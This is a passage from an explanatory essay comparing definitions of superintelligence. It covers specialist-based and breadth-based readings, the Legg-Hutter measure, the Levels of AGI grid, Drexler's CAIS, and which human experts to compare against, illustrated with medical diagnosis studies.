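# Defining superintelligence as AI that outperforms human specialists

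## What the specialist-based definition says

Superintelligence means intelligence well above the human level, but writers disagree about how many fields the superiority must cover, which humans a machine must outperform, and by how much.

Under a specialist-based definition, an AI is superintelligent if it outperforms trained human specialists in particular fields, such as chess, radiology or number theory, and can also learn, plan and make fast decisions without waiting for a person. A breadth-based definition covers all or nearly all fields at once. A machine that read X-rays better than every radiologist might meet the specialist-based definition, but it would meet the breadth-based one only if it also outperformed people in nearly every other field.

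Two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call this kind of problem an "illusion of consensus", in which people who use the same term wrongly believe they mean the same thing by it. They mainly criticize the term "artificial general intelligence", but they note that people have similar disagreements about "superintelligence".

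### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI performs a fixed set of tasks in a small domain, sometimes extremely well. The usual example is Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car with a chessboard in front of its camera could not submit a legal move. A narrow system that beats every human in its field is a narrow superhuman system. Many narrow systems, such as voice assistants, do not reach that level.

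Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. People dispute whether any existing system qualifies. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson described a general-purpose system that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs humans do. An employer could teach such a system bookkeeping and then airline scheduling. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues include Nilsson's description in their collection of AGI definitions.

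*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives an intuitive picture of superintelligence as a system more cognitively capable than large organizations of humans. An imaginary example is a single system that does better work than a drug company's entire research division and also better work than a law firm.

Many writers place AI on a single scale of intelligence, with narrow AI below humans, AGI level with them and superintelligence above. On this scale, Deep Blue ranks below the people it beat because it could only play chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the scale. They argue that intelligence involves a great many goals and environments, and that nobody has a non-arbitrary way to weight them all into a single score. A specialist-based definition doesn't need such a score, since it compares machines and humans within a field.

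The specialist-based definition has to stretch the word "superintelligence", but other uses of the word do too. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to augment human thinking, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the idea of "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass people in one cognitive domain and are useless outside it. Its examples are Deep Blue and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi. The philosopher Susan Schneider prefers to call such systems "savants" and keeps "superintelligence" for the broad kind.

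### Good and Bostrom

The breadth-based tradition goes back to the statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

Good's argument depends on the word "all". He observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every such activity could build a better machine than any person could. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Without "all", the argument works only for a system whose fields include machine design.

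Good's definition doesn't specify how an ultraintelligent machine would work, though he had firm opinions on the subject. He expected the first one to use vast artificial neural circuitry and to learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, with an instructor teaching it rather as one teaches a child. He declined to guess how later machines, designed by other machines, would work. The definition doesn't require independence either, so a machine that did nothing without permission could still be ultraintelligent in his sense. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

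Bostrom's wording shifted over the years. Bostrom (1998), *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He meant this to cover wisdom and dealing with other people as well as creative work in science. He explicitly left the mechanism open, so a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue could qualify, conscious or not. Bostrom (2009), a short essay called *Superintelligence*, described a general intelligence far ahead of the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain". His 2014 book of the same name has the version most people now quote, an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest".

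These versions are similar, but a judge could reach different conclusions depending on which one they used. The first two compare the machine with the best human brains, while the last compares it only with "humans", which might mean the best people or typical ones. Bostrom's 2014 version also adds "of interest" without specifying whose interest counts.

In the 1998 paper, Bostrom also explains why a company, or the whole scientific community, is not a superintelligence. Such bodies can do things no individual can, but he argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". This example implicitly brings in speed, which he discusses explicitly in the 2009 essay. There he notes that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one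 and that people can easily copy a machine mind. He gives these as reasons to think superintelligence is possible, but does not make them conditions for being superintelligent.

### Why the definition lists abilities

Good's and Bostrom's definitions are both based on what a machine achieves compared with what people achieve, regardless of its method. The specialist-based definition also includes a result, outperforming human specialists, but adds a list of abilities.

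One good reason for the list is that outperforming people in one specialty doesn't guarantee that a machine can learn or plan. A machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities can do both more or less by definition, since mastering a new subject and planning a campaign are intellectual activities. Good saw the problem in chess. He wrote that a program could sometimes beat a grandmaster merely by using a stored opening trap, which would be "a hollow victory". He suggested shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, so that memorized openings would be of little use. As Good's docile machine shows, no amount of breadth guarantees independence, so anyone who cares about independence has to add it to the definition separately.

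However, the list would exclude a system that beat every specialist in a field by a method that nobody would describe as planning. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the definition is for. Planning and independence matter more to someone worried about a machine acting out of human control than to someone worried about specialists' jobs, who needs to know only whether the system outperforms them.

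Some other definitions include abilities. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reproduce Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition of "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition closer to the specialist-based one. It defines "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as intelligence that can learn to outdo humans "at anything important that we can do" and can also fill in gaps where humans have no skill.

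Goldfeder and colleagues sort existing definitions of AGI by two choices. One is whether the AI must already be able to do tasks or be able to learn them. The other is scope, which ranges from anything at all to only the important things humans can do. They favor learning, partly because the speed at which a system adapts to a new task is a natural measure of it. They argue that a definition based on doing tasks requires evaluators to test an ever-growing list of them.

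The specialist-based definition combines both options in their first choice, because the system must already outperform specialists and must also be able to learn. Its scope can be narrower than anything on their list. A system that beats the specialists in three fields but could never learn a fourth might satisfy the specialist-based definition, if learning within the three fields is enough, but it would fall far short of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system with an extraordinary capacity to learn that had not yet learned anything might qualify as Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence but would fail the specialist-based definition. Endless testing is also less of a worry for the specialist-based definition, provided that somebody names the fields in advance.

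### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described "powerful AI" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His description combines a comparison with top experts, long stretches of independent work and a stated speed. He repeated the definition in full in a January 2026 essay on risks, which Fortune (2026) presented as a follow-up to the earlier essay on benefits.

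As Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, sets it out, powerful AI has these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can use everything available to a person working remotely, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, with more skill than the most capable humans.
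- It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and complete them autonomously, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification where necessary.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together.

His summary is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He doesn't call it superintelligence, and he dislikes the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and loaded with hype. One alternative he offers, "Expert-Level Science and Engineering", is close to a specialist-based definition. His "most relevant fields" covers far more than one or two fields, but a good deal fewer than Bostrom's "practically every field".

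Amodei's description is more specific than Good's or Bostrom's, but parts of it are imprecise. Three of the five fields he names (programming, mathematics and engineering) have no Nobel Prize, so there the Nobel comparison can only indicate a level of distinction. He leaves learning and planning off the list but includes them in a footnote to the 2024 essay, where he defines "intelligence" as a general problem-solving capability that includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity.

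The speed figure is based on how fast AI systems read and write, which may not be the same as how fast they make good decisions. According to another footnote, systems at the time could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20, which is 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In the 2026 essay, Amodei says that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", but in the same sentence he says his imaginary country can take ten cognitive actions for every one that humans take. It seems best to read all these figures as rough orders of magnitude.

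The requirement for millions of copies is odd because it depends on how much computing hardware somebody owns. The same model running on a single machine would be just as clever but would not meet the description. The requirement still makes sense because Amodei was describing the level of AI at which he would worry about civilization, and that depends on the number of copies as well as how clever each one is.

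### The questions a judge must answer

A judge applying the specialist-based definition, or a legislator putting it in a statute, has to settle six questions that its short wording leaves open. The table shows how far each definition resolves them.

| Question | Specialist-based definition | Good | Bostrom, 1998 | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many fields? | Particular fields, no number given | All intellectual activities | Practically every field | Most relevant fields |
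| Which humans? | Specialists in the field | Any person, however clever | The best human brains | Nobel Prize winners; for computer work, the most capable humans |
| What learning? | Required, kind not stated | Not listed | Not listed | Part of "intelligence" |
| What planning? | Required, kind not stated | Not listed | Not listed | Part of "intelligence" |
| How fast? | "Fast", with no figure | Not listed | Not listed | Roughly 10 to 100 times human speed |
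| How independent? | No waiting for a person | Not listed | Not listed | Tasks of hours to weeks, with requests for clarification |

The definition doesn't settle whether the X-ray machine counts as superintelligent. The judge first has to decide whether reading chest X-rays is a field in its own right or a small part of radiology, and whether outperforming specialists in one field is enough.

The definition also leaves open which specialists the AI must outperform, and under what conditions. "Specialists" could mean ordinary hospital radiologists or the best one in the world, working alone under a time limit or in a group with reference books. The definition doesn't set a margin either, so a lead of half a percentage point counts as outperforming. A 2010 definition by the philosopher David Chalmers, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, requires a superintelligence to be at least as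 far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Learning might mean that the machine acquired its skill from examples before the hospital bought it, which could be true of many ordinary products. Or it might mean that the machine keeps improving from the cases it sees, which is much harder to achieve. Reading a single image takes little planning, so the machine would have to show that it plans well in another task, perhaps scheduling follow-up scans, where it may be no better than the hospital's clerks. The definition doesn't specify whether a system must learn and plan in the same field in which it outperforms specialists.

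Speed also has to be measured against something, such as a radiologist's reading time or the time in which the patient needs an answer. Independence depends on permission as well as ability. If a hospital requires a doctor's signature on every report, the machine has to wait for a person even if it could do the whole job alone. Whoever applies the definition must then decide whether the hospital's rule counts against the machine.

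## Deciding how many fields a system must win

A machine that reads X-rays better than every radiologist has won one field. Whether one field is enough depends on how a judge reads the phrase "outperforms specialists in their fields", which can mean any of the following:

- **One field.** A single system beats the experts of at least one field.
- **Nearly every field.** A single system beats the experts of almost every field there is.
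- **Many systems.** Separate systems each beat the experts of one field, and together they cover the whole range.

The difference between the one-field and nearly-every-field readings is easiest to see in symbols. Let F be the list of fields, s(f) the system's score in a field f, and h(f) the score of that field's specialists. The one-field reading requires that

∃f ∈ F such that s(f) > h(f)

where ∃ means "there exists". The strictest broad reading requires that

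∀f ∈ F, s(f) > h(f)

where ∀ means "for all". "Nearly every" relaxes this by letting the system lose some share ε of the fields. Good's ultraintelligent machine has ε at zero. Bostrom's "practically every field" allows some losses but gives no figure. If the list had 200 fields, an ε of 0.05 would let a system lose ten of them.

Both formulas depend on who chooses the list of fields. Under the one-field reading, a developer can make almost any product pass by defining a small enough field. A pocket calculator, for example, would pass because it beats everyone at long division. The obvious remedy is to count only fields that people train for and work in as specialists. That rules out long division, but people could still disagree about whether reading chest X-rays counts as a field.

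Under the nearly-every-field reading, splitting a field changes the result. Suppose a system beats lawyers and accountants but loses to doctors, so it wins two fields out of three. If the judge divides medicine into 20 specialties and the system loses them all, the same system wins two out of 22. A judge therefore needs to settle the list of fields before seeing any scores.

Another option is to list mental abilities instead of occupations. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from researchers at Google, proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. A list like this avoids disputes about where a field such as radiology ends, but it fits a specialist-based definition badly because people aren't employed as specialists in abilities such as memory.

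### Combining scores across fields

Even with an agreed list of fields, the judge needs a rule for combining the scores into one verdict. Suppose a test covers four fields and the specialist in each scores 100. System A scores 110 in all four. System B scores 600 in the first field and 40 in each of the other three.

| Rule | System A | System B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 110 | 180 | B |
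| Best score | 110 | 600 | B |
| Worst score | 110 | 40 | A |
| Fields won | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | A |

B has the higher average because its surplus of 500 points in one field outweighs its total shortfall of 180 in the others. Anyone who needed work done in those other fields would do much better hiring the specialists. Weighting the fields doesn't remove the problem. B overtakes A once the first field has more than an eighth of the total weight, if the other three share the rest equally.

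Averaging also assumes that points mean the same thing in every field. It isn't clear what scoring six times as high as a radiologist would mean, and many tests have a maximum score. If the first test were capped at 150, B's average would fall to 67.5, well below the specialist's, but B would still have won one field. Counting wins is more robust because it needs only a ranking within each field. However, it ignores the margin of each win, so a system scoring 101 everywhere would tie with A.

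*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) takes the worst-score approach. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory, tool use and social interaction, and scores a system in each family by its worst result on any set of tests in that family. To reach a given level, the system must clear that level's threshold in every family. With thresholds of 100 in the four-field example, A would pass and B would fail. The rule is harsh because a single badly designed test could hold back an otherwise excellent system.

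Suppose a third system, System C, scores exactly 100 in all four fields. It outperforms no specialist, so it fails the specialist-based definition under every reading. Yet no single person could match it, because nobody is an expert in everything. Genewein and colleagues consider a system like this, at expert level but no higher across a broad range of tasks, and think it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their informal definitions of AGI and superintelligence. Anyone who agrees with them has to count breadth itself as a way of exceeding humans, which a field-by-field comparison of scores doesn't measure.

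### The Legg-Hutter measure

One way to avoid choosing fields is to include every possible task. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They picture an agent that acts, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward, over and over. Its intelligence is a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment:

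Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over all μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, meaning the system under test.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after each action. A game of chess is an example. The rewards build in the goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
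- V(μ, π) is the expected total reward that the agent collects in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

The weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with each extra bit of program length, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally.

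Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Their example is an intelligence test question in which people must continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, which is the answer marked correct, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter infer that people consider it intelligent to use Occam's razor. Under their weighting, an agent scores higher if it makes the same sort of guess.

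Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure. It excels in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue scores poorly in the others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, picks the action that looks best 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The basic learner scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments.

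The sum is a kind of average, but a system like System B can't use brilliance at chess to make up for failing everywhere else. The total reward in any environment can't exceed 1, so no environment can add more than its own weight to the sum.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding K(μ), the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs will run for a very long time without finishing, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A computer can search for shorter descriptions, but it can't in general confirm that it has found the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and develop an approximation for practical tests.

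Apart from computability, the measure is hard to use here because it weights each environment by how simple it is to describe, regardless of how much people care about it. A realistic simulation of a hospital would need a very long program, so medicine would count for almost nothing. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. Without Occam's razor, the weights need another basis. The formula also doesn't compare systems with specialists or set a score at which superintelligence begins.

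Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter measure only as a conceptual foundation. They say AGI and superintelligence should differ significantly in their scores, but don't try to put a number on either. They also mention that one could restrict the sum to tasks of current and future human interest. This would make the measure far more relevant to a judge, but the judge would again have to decide which tasks to list.

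### The "Levels of AGI" grid

The best-known practical scheme separates the number of fields from the level of performance. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), places systems on a grid whose rows show performance relative to people. The columns are "narrow", for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and "general", for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

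| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples, as of September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
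| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

The percentiles from level 2 upward refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso" and later renamed.

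Only the bottom right cell, for systems that are both superhuman and general, is named "artificial superintelligence". AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, is in the same row. Morris and colleagues judge that it does this better than the world's top scientists, and call it "Superhuman Narrow AI". The grid thus has separate names for systems that outperform specialists in one field and systems that do so in nearly every field.

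A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT and similar models wrote short essays and simple code at the competent level, but they were at the emerging level on most tasks, including mathematics, so they rated as "Emerging AGI" overall. "Levels of AGI" does not specify how many tasks "most" requires, which leaves ε, in the notation used earlier, open. It suggests a very high percentage but probably not 100%, since individual people also perform unevenly and still count as generally intelligent.

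"Levels of AGI" doesn't supply a list of tasks. It argues that nobody could write down everything a general intelligence can do, so a test should keep growing as people agree on new tasks. Showing that a system falls short of a level is easier than showing that it reaches one, since a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. By the paper's standard, a system would count as general for practical purposes once it has passed most of a broad test, including tasks the testers added themselves, and its remaining failures are very specialized or unusual.

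The superhuman row doesn't measure how far a system exceeds the best human. If the specialist's 100 in the four-field example stood for the best human performance, B's 600 in the first field would rate no higher than a 101. A very high score in one field therefore can't make up for failures in the other three. But a system that barely beats the best human in every field also gets the same rating as one that wins by a wide margin, so the row requires a much smaller lead than Chalmers's comparison between humans and mice implies.

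A system that beats the specialists in 30 fields out of 100 does not fit well in either of the grid's two columns, because it is broader than a narrow system like Stockfish but not superhuman in general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes a path through the middle of the grid for "specialized generalist" systems, from emerging to expert AGI. Morris and colleagues suggest that developers publish the mix of levels at which each leading model performs. That profile would be more useful to a judge than a single label, because the judge could apply any of the rules above to it.

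### Many narrow systems working together

The strict broad reading requires one system that wins every field (∃s ∀f), while the many-systems reading requires only that for every field there is some system that wins it (∀f ∃s). Under the many-systems reading, a chess engine, a translation program and an X-ray reader could each contribute one field, even if three companies owned them and they had never exchanged data.

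The engineer Eric Drexler developed the fullest version of this idea at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) calls it Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. A service is a bounded task that an AI system performs, such as translating a document or designing a part. Developing a new AI system is also a set of tasks, so AI can increasingly automate that too. Drexler expects this to produce a growing range of services, many of them superintelligent, without anyone having to build a single all-purpose agent.

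He compares the services to tiles covering a space of tasks. Similar tasks lie close together in this space, and a broader service is a larger tile. Drexler suggests how such a system could handle a request:

1. It represents the request as a long list of numbers that captures the kind of task, the subject and any constraints, such as how quickly the user needs an answer.
2. It looks for services whose own lists of numbers are close to that one, and passes the request to the best match.
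3. If no service is close enough, a slower and more expensive system trains a new one for the task.
4. If that fails too, a still broader system does the research needed to design one.

Online retailers already use a similar matching method. Drexler cites Alibaba, which used it to recommend products from a catalog of billions of items.

He argues that an integrated and extensible set of services would amount to general intelligence. In slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he wrote that the "C" in CAIS does the work of the "G" in AGI. His main analogy is with companies. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, and it gets them from people who trained separately. He thinks having one person do all these jobs would bring little benefit, since most of what a chemist knows is of no use to an accountant.

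The main objection is that dividing up the work may be much harder than this suggests. Richard Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler several times and remained skeptical, argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He also argues that many complex tasks don't separate into neat parts. To write his own essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise that impression as he went along, and he doesn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing.

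Ngo adds that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to build those faculties once, in a single system that picks up new tasks quickly. The services would also need a coordinator for unfamiliar problems. That coordinator would need a broad understanding of the world and an ability to plan, so it would start to look like the general agent that the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

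Drexler has a partial answer in a translation system that researchers trained as a single network. It contained thousands of small components, which came to specialize in different aspects of language during training without anyone assigning them roles. This shows that a task that looks indivisible can have parts. But the parts emerged through joint training, and Ngo objects to an arrangement in which humans specify, or at least understand, each service's role, not to modular systems in general.

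Developments since 2019 have favored Ngo's view on this point. A single large language model can now translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions, so breadth has come largely from general systems. The way companies use these systems still resembles what Drexler described, since they often adapt one general model to many bounded jobs and link several models together.

The objection suggests testing a collection of services on tasks that cross fields, since it might beat the specialists in every field separately and still do badly at such work. In drug development, for example, a change that makes a molecule safer can also make it harder to manufacture, so the chemistry and the engineering have to be settled together. If the collection does well on these tasks, there is little reason to deny that it is one system, and it then qualifies under the nearly-every-field reading.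 Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. If the collection fails, or if nothing connects its parts, the many-systems reading describes an industry rather than a particular superintelligent machine.

### Calling a system superintelligent in one field

Bostrom adds the qualifier "domain-specific" when he applies the word "superintelligence" to a single field. People have proposed the idea for fields much less clearly defined than chess. *AI as IA* discusses an AI adviser on moral decisions, which the ethicists Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu imagine as better informed than any human moral expert. According to the paper, such an adviser would be superhuman at moral reasoning without needing to be an AGI. The qualifier is clear in this case, but it would be hard to say how to score the adviser or who the specialists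 are.

Microsoft has adopted similar language for medicine. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the published *New England Journal of Medicine* cases it was tested on, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians, and at lower cost. In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who led Microsoft AI, set out a wider aim he called "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI that stays within limits, serves people and tends to focus on particular domains. Medicine was one of his main examples.

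The 2025 result is impressive, but it covers one part of medicine. The system was tested on 304 written cases and did not examine patients, treat them or follow them over time. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that the test removed much of the complexity of real practice, and that the 21 doctors, who averaged 20%, had to work without textbooks or colleagues. They also point out that the doctors were generalists. A specialist-based definition would require comparing the system with cardiologists on heart cases and neurologists on brain cases, which the study didn't do.

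"Medical superintelligence" also raises the question of breadth within a single field. It could mean outperforming doctors at diagnosis alone, or in nearly every specialty and every part of the job. The first meaning is close to the one-field reading, while the second applies the nearly-every-field reading to specialties such as cardiology, surgery and psychiatry instead of fields such as law and chess.

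Several writers would reserve "superintelligence" for broad systems. Genewein and colleagues rule out AlphaFold and AlphaGo because each is superhuman in only one domain, and Schneider uses the term "savant" for the same purpose. The physicist Anthony Aguirre also has a political reason. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines AGI as combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and uses "superintelligence" for a version far beyond human level. He wants governments to prevent both, but he wants companies to build powerful AI tools that lack the full combination, including tools for medicine and science. If "superintelligence" covered a system that excels only at reading X-rays, his proposal would seem to ban the kind of tool he wants companies to build.

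On the other hand, if "superintelligence" is reserved for systems that outperform specialists in nearly every field, the term can't describe a system that already outperforms the experts in one profession. A radiologist deciding whether to retrain, for example, gains little from knowing that the system can't practice law. *AI as IA* argues that domain-specific superintelligences alone could cause serious social disruption and threaten many occupations. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and question whether generality is the right goal.

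A less obvious argument for the single-field use is that being the best in one field may take a great deal of general knowledge. Drexler describes translation as a potentially superintelligent service and observes that a translator could benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology, chemistry and engineering. Such a system would draw on far more knowledge than Deep Blue while still doing only one job. Calling both systems narrow describes their output correctly but hides this difference.

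The case for reserving the unqualified word for broad systems seems stronger. Good and Bostrom used it, or its forerunner, that way, and a reader who sees "superintelligence" with no field attached will probably assume abilities that a narrow system doesn't have. Phrases like "superintelligent at diagnosis" give advocates of the single-field use most of what they want without that confusion. A specialist-based definition can also avoid it if the definition names its fields, sets how many of them a system must win, and doesn't let a high score in one make up for a loss in another.

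## Choosing which humans to compare against

Naming the fields settles only part of the comparison. A judge who accepts chest X-rays as a field must still decide whose readings the machine has to beat. The candidates form a ladder:

| Human standard | Whom an X-ray reader would have to beat |
|---|---|
| Median adult | A person with no medical training |
| Median practitioner | An ordinary hospital radiologist |
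| 90th percentile | A radiologist better than nine out of ten colleagues |
| Best living expert | The best reader of chest X-rays in the world |
| Expert team | Several radiologists and a lung specialist, with time to confer |
| Whole research field | Everyone who works on chest imaging, coordinated for years on one problem |

The median adult is too low a standard for a specialist-based definition, because the median adult can't read an X-ray at all. This standard matters more for defining AGI. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly median human level on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the "Competent" level in "Levels of AGI", although that level uses the median of skilled adults. The median adult and the median skilled adult are close in ability at writing an email but very far apart at radiology.

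The same AI result can beat one group of humans and fall short of a more specialized one. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes a test of 28 physicians on five cases of rare blood disease. Seven had recently finished residency, seven were attending physicians from other specialties, and 14 were hematologists at two levels of seniority. Working unaided, the hematologists did significantly better than the other physicians. A system that scored between the two groups would outperform experienced doctors from other specialties but not hematologists.

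A team isn't always a higher standard than its best member. For example, a committee of radiologists can do worse than its most accurate reader if it talks that person out of a correct answer.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Genewein and colleagues set a very demanding standard for superintelligence. At a minimum, the system must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology, education and textbooks available in 2010. It must also finish in a tenth of the time or less, and do so across virtually all areas of human activity.

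A group of 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 years of work, and the system would have at most one year to do better. Genewein and colleagues compare such a group to an entire specialized research field or a large corporation. To deal with the committee problem, they credit the human side with the best result that people recruited from the whole population could achieve, whether it comes from a group of ideal size or from one brilliant individual.

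The threshold has a date because a standard of "whatever experts can do" rises as better tools and education make people more capable. AI makes this problem much worse. If experts may use anything they can build, they could in principle match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues consider this contrary to the spirit of the term. They judge that even the enormous group in their definition, with ten years and 2010 technology, could not build a superintelligence.

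Genewein and colleagues also considered a test that isn't tied to a date, which they call the "human obsolescence" definition. It counts a system as superintelligent if the system performs virtually the same alone as it does alongside a large group of humans. They decided against it partly because it sets a higher bar, perhaps a much higher one, since people equipped with AI might still add something long after AI had overtaken unaided humans. They also think the definition could wrongly suggest that people would be obsolete. Even if people could add no cognitive work to a system's output, they would still be needed to direct it toward results they find useful.

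This threshold can't be tested directly, because no one can assemble 20,000 experts for a decade and take away everything invented since 2010. The closest available evidence would be a system solving, within a year, a problem that a field had worked on for decades before 2010 without success. Even that would be weak evidence, because few problems have ever had tens of thousands of people working on them in a coordinated way. It is also hard to say what the experts could have done in fields that barely existed in 2010, such as training large language models.

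The threshold is far too high for a definition that compares AI with specialists rather than whole research fields. But fixing a date is useful, because a standard that states which tools the specialists may use, and from which year, won't shift as the tools improve.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

The research behind Microsoft's phrase "medical superintelligence" used a much lower standard. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned the 304 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases into an interactive exercise:

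1. The doctor or AI reads a summary of the patient, usually two or three sentences long.
2. The doctor or AI asks questions and orders specific tests. A language model with access to the full case file reveals a finding only in response to a request for it. If the published case has no result for a test, the model invents one that fits.
3. The doctor or AI commits to a single diagnosis.
4. Another language model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

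The 21 doctors practiced in the US or UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, and each completed 36 on average. The best doctor got 41% right, about twice the average of 20%. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3 model, got 79.9% right across all 304 cases in an economical setting and 85.5% in its most accurate one. The difference in case sets doesn't explain the gap, because AI systems tended to do better on the 56 recent cases than on the full set.

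A system that scored 30% would have beaten the average doctor in this study and lost to the best one. MAI-DxO easily beat both, but so did GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot model from 2024, which scored 49.3%. It seems much more likely that the study's 21 generalists are a poor stand-in for the world's best diagnosticians than that GPT-4o is superhuman at diagnosis.

Nori and colleagues told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information. They had good reason to rule out searching, since the published cases are online and the doctors could have found the answers. They ruled out language models to measure the doctors' own ability. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that doctors normally have such help and might refer harder cases to specialists, and they call their physician results a first-order approximation. They also point out that none of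 the patients were healthy, so the study couldn't measure how often the system finds disease where there is none.

The comparison was lopsided in another way, because MAI-DxO imitates a team. One language model plays five doctors, who keep a list of likely diagnoses, choose tests, challenge the leading theory, watch the costs and check the quality of the work. The version that scored 85.5% runs several of these panels and combines their answers. The human doctors each worked alone. Nori and colleagues leave open whether such systems should be compared with individual physicians or with hospital-like teams of generalists and specialists. They also argue that it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of these cases. That is a good argument for comparing MAI-DxO with a team.

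### Doctors with their normal tools

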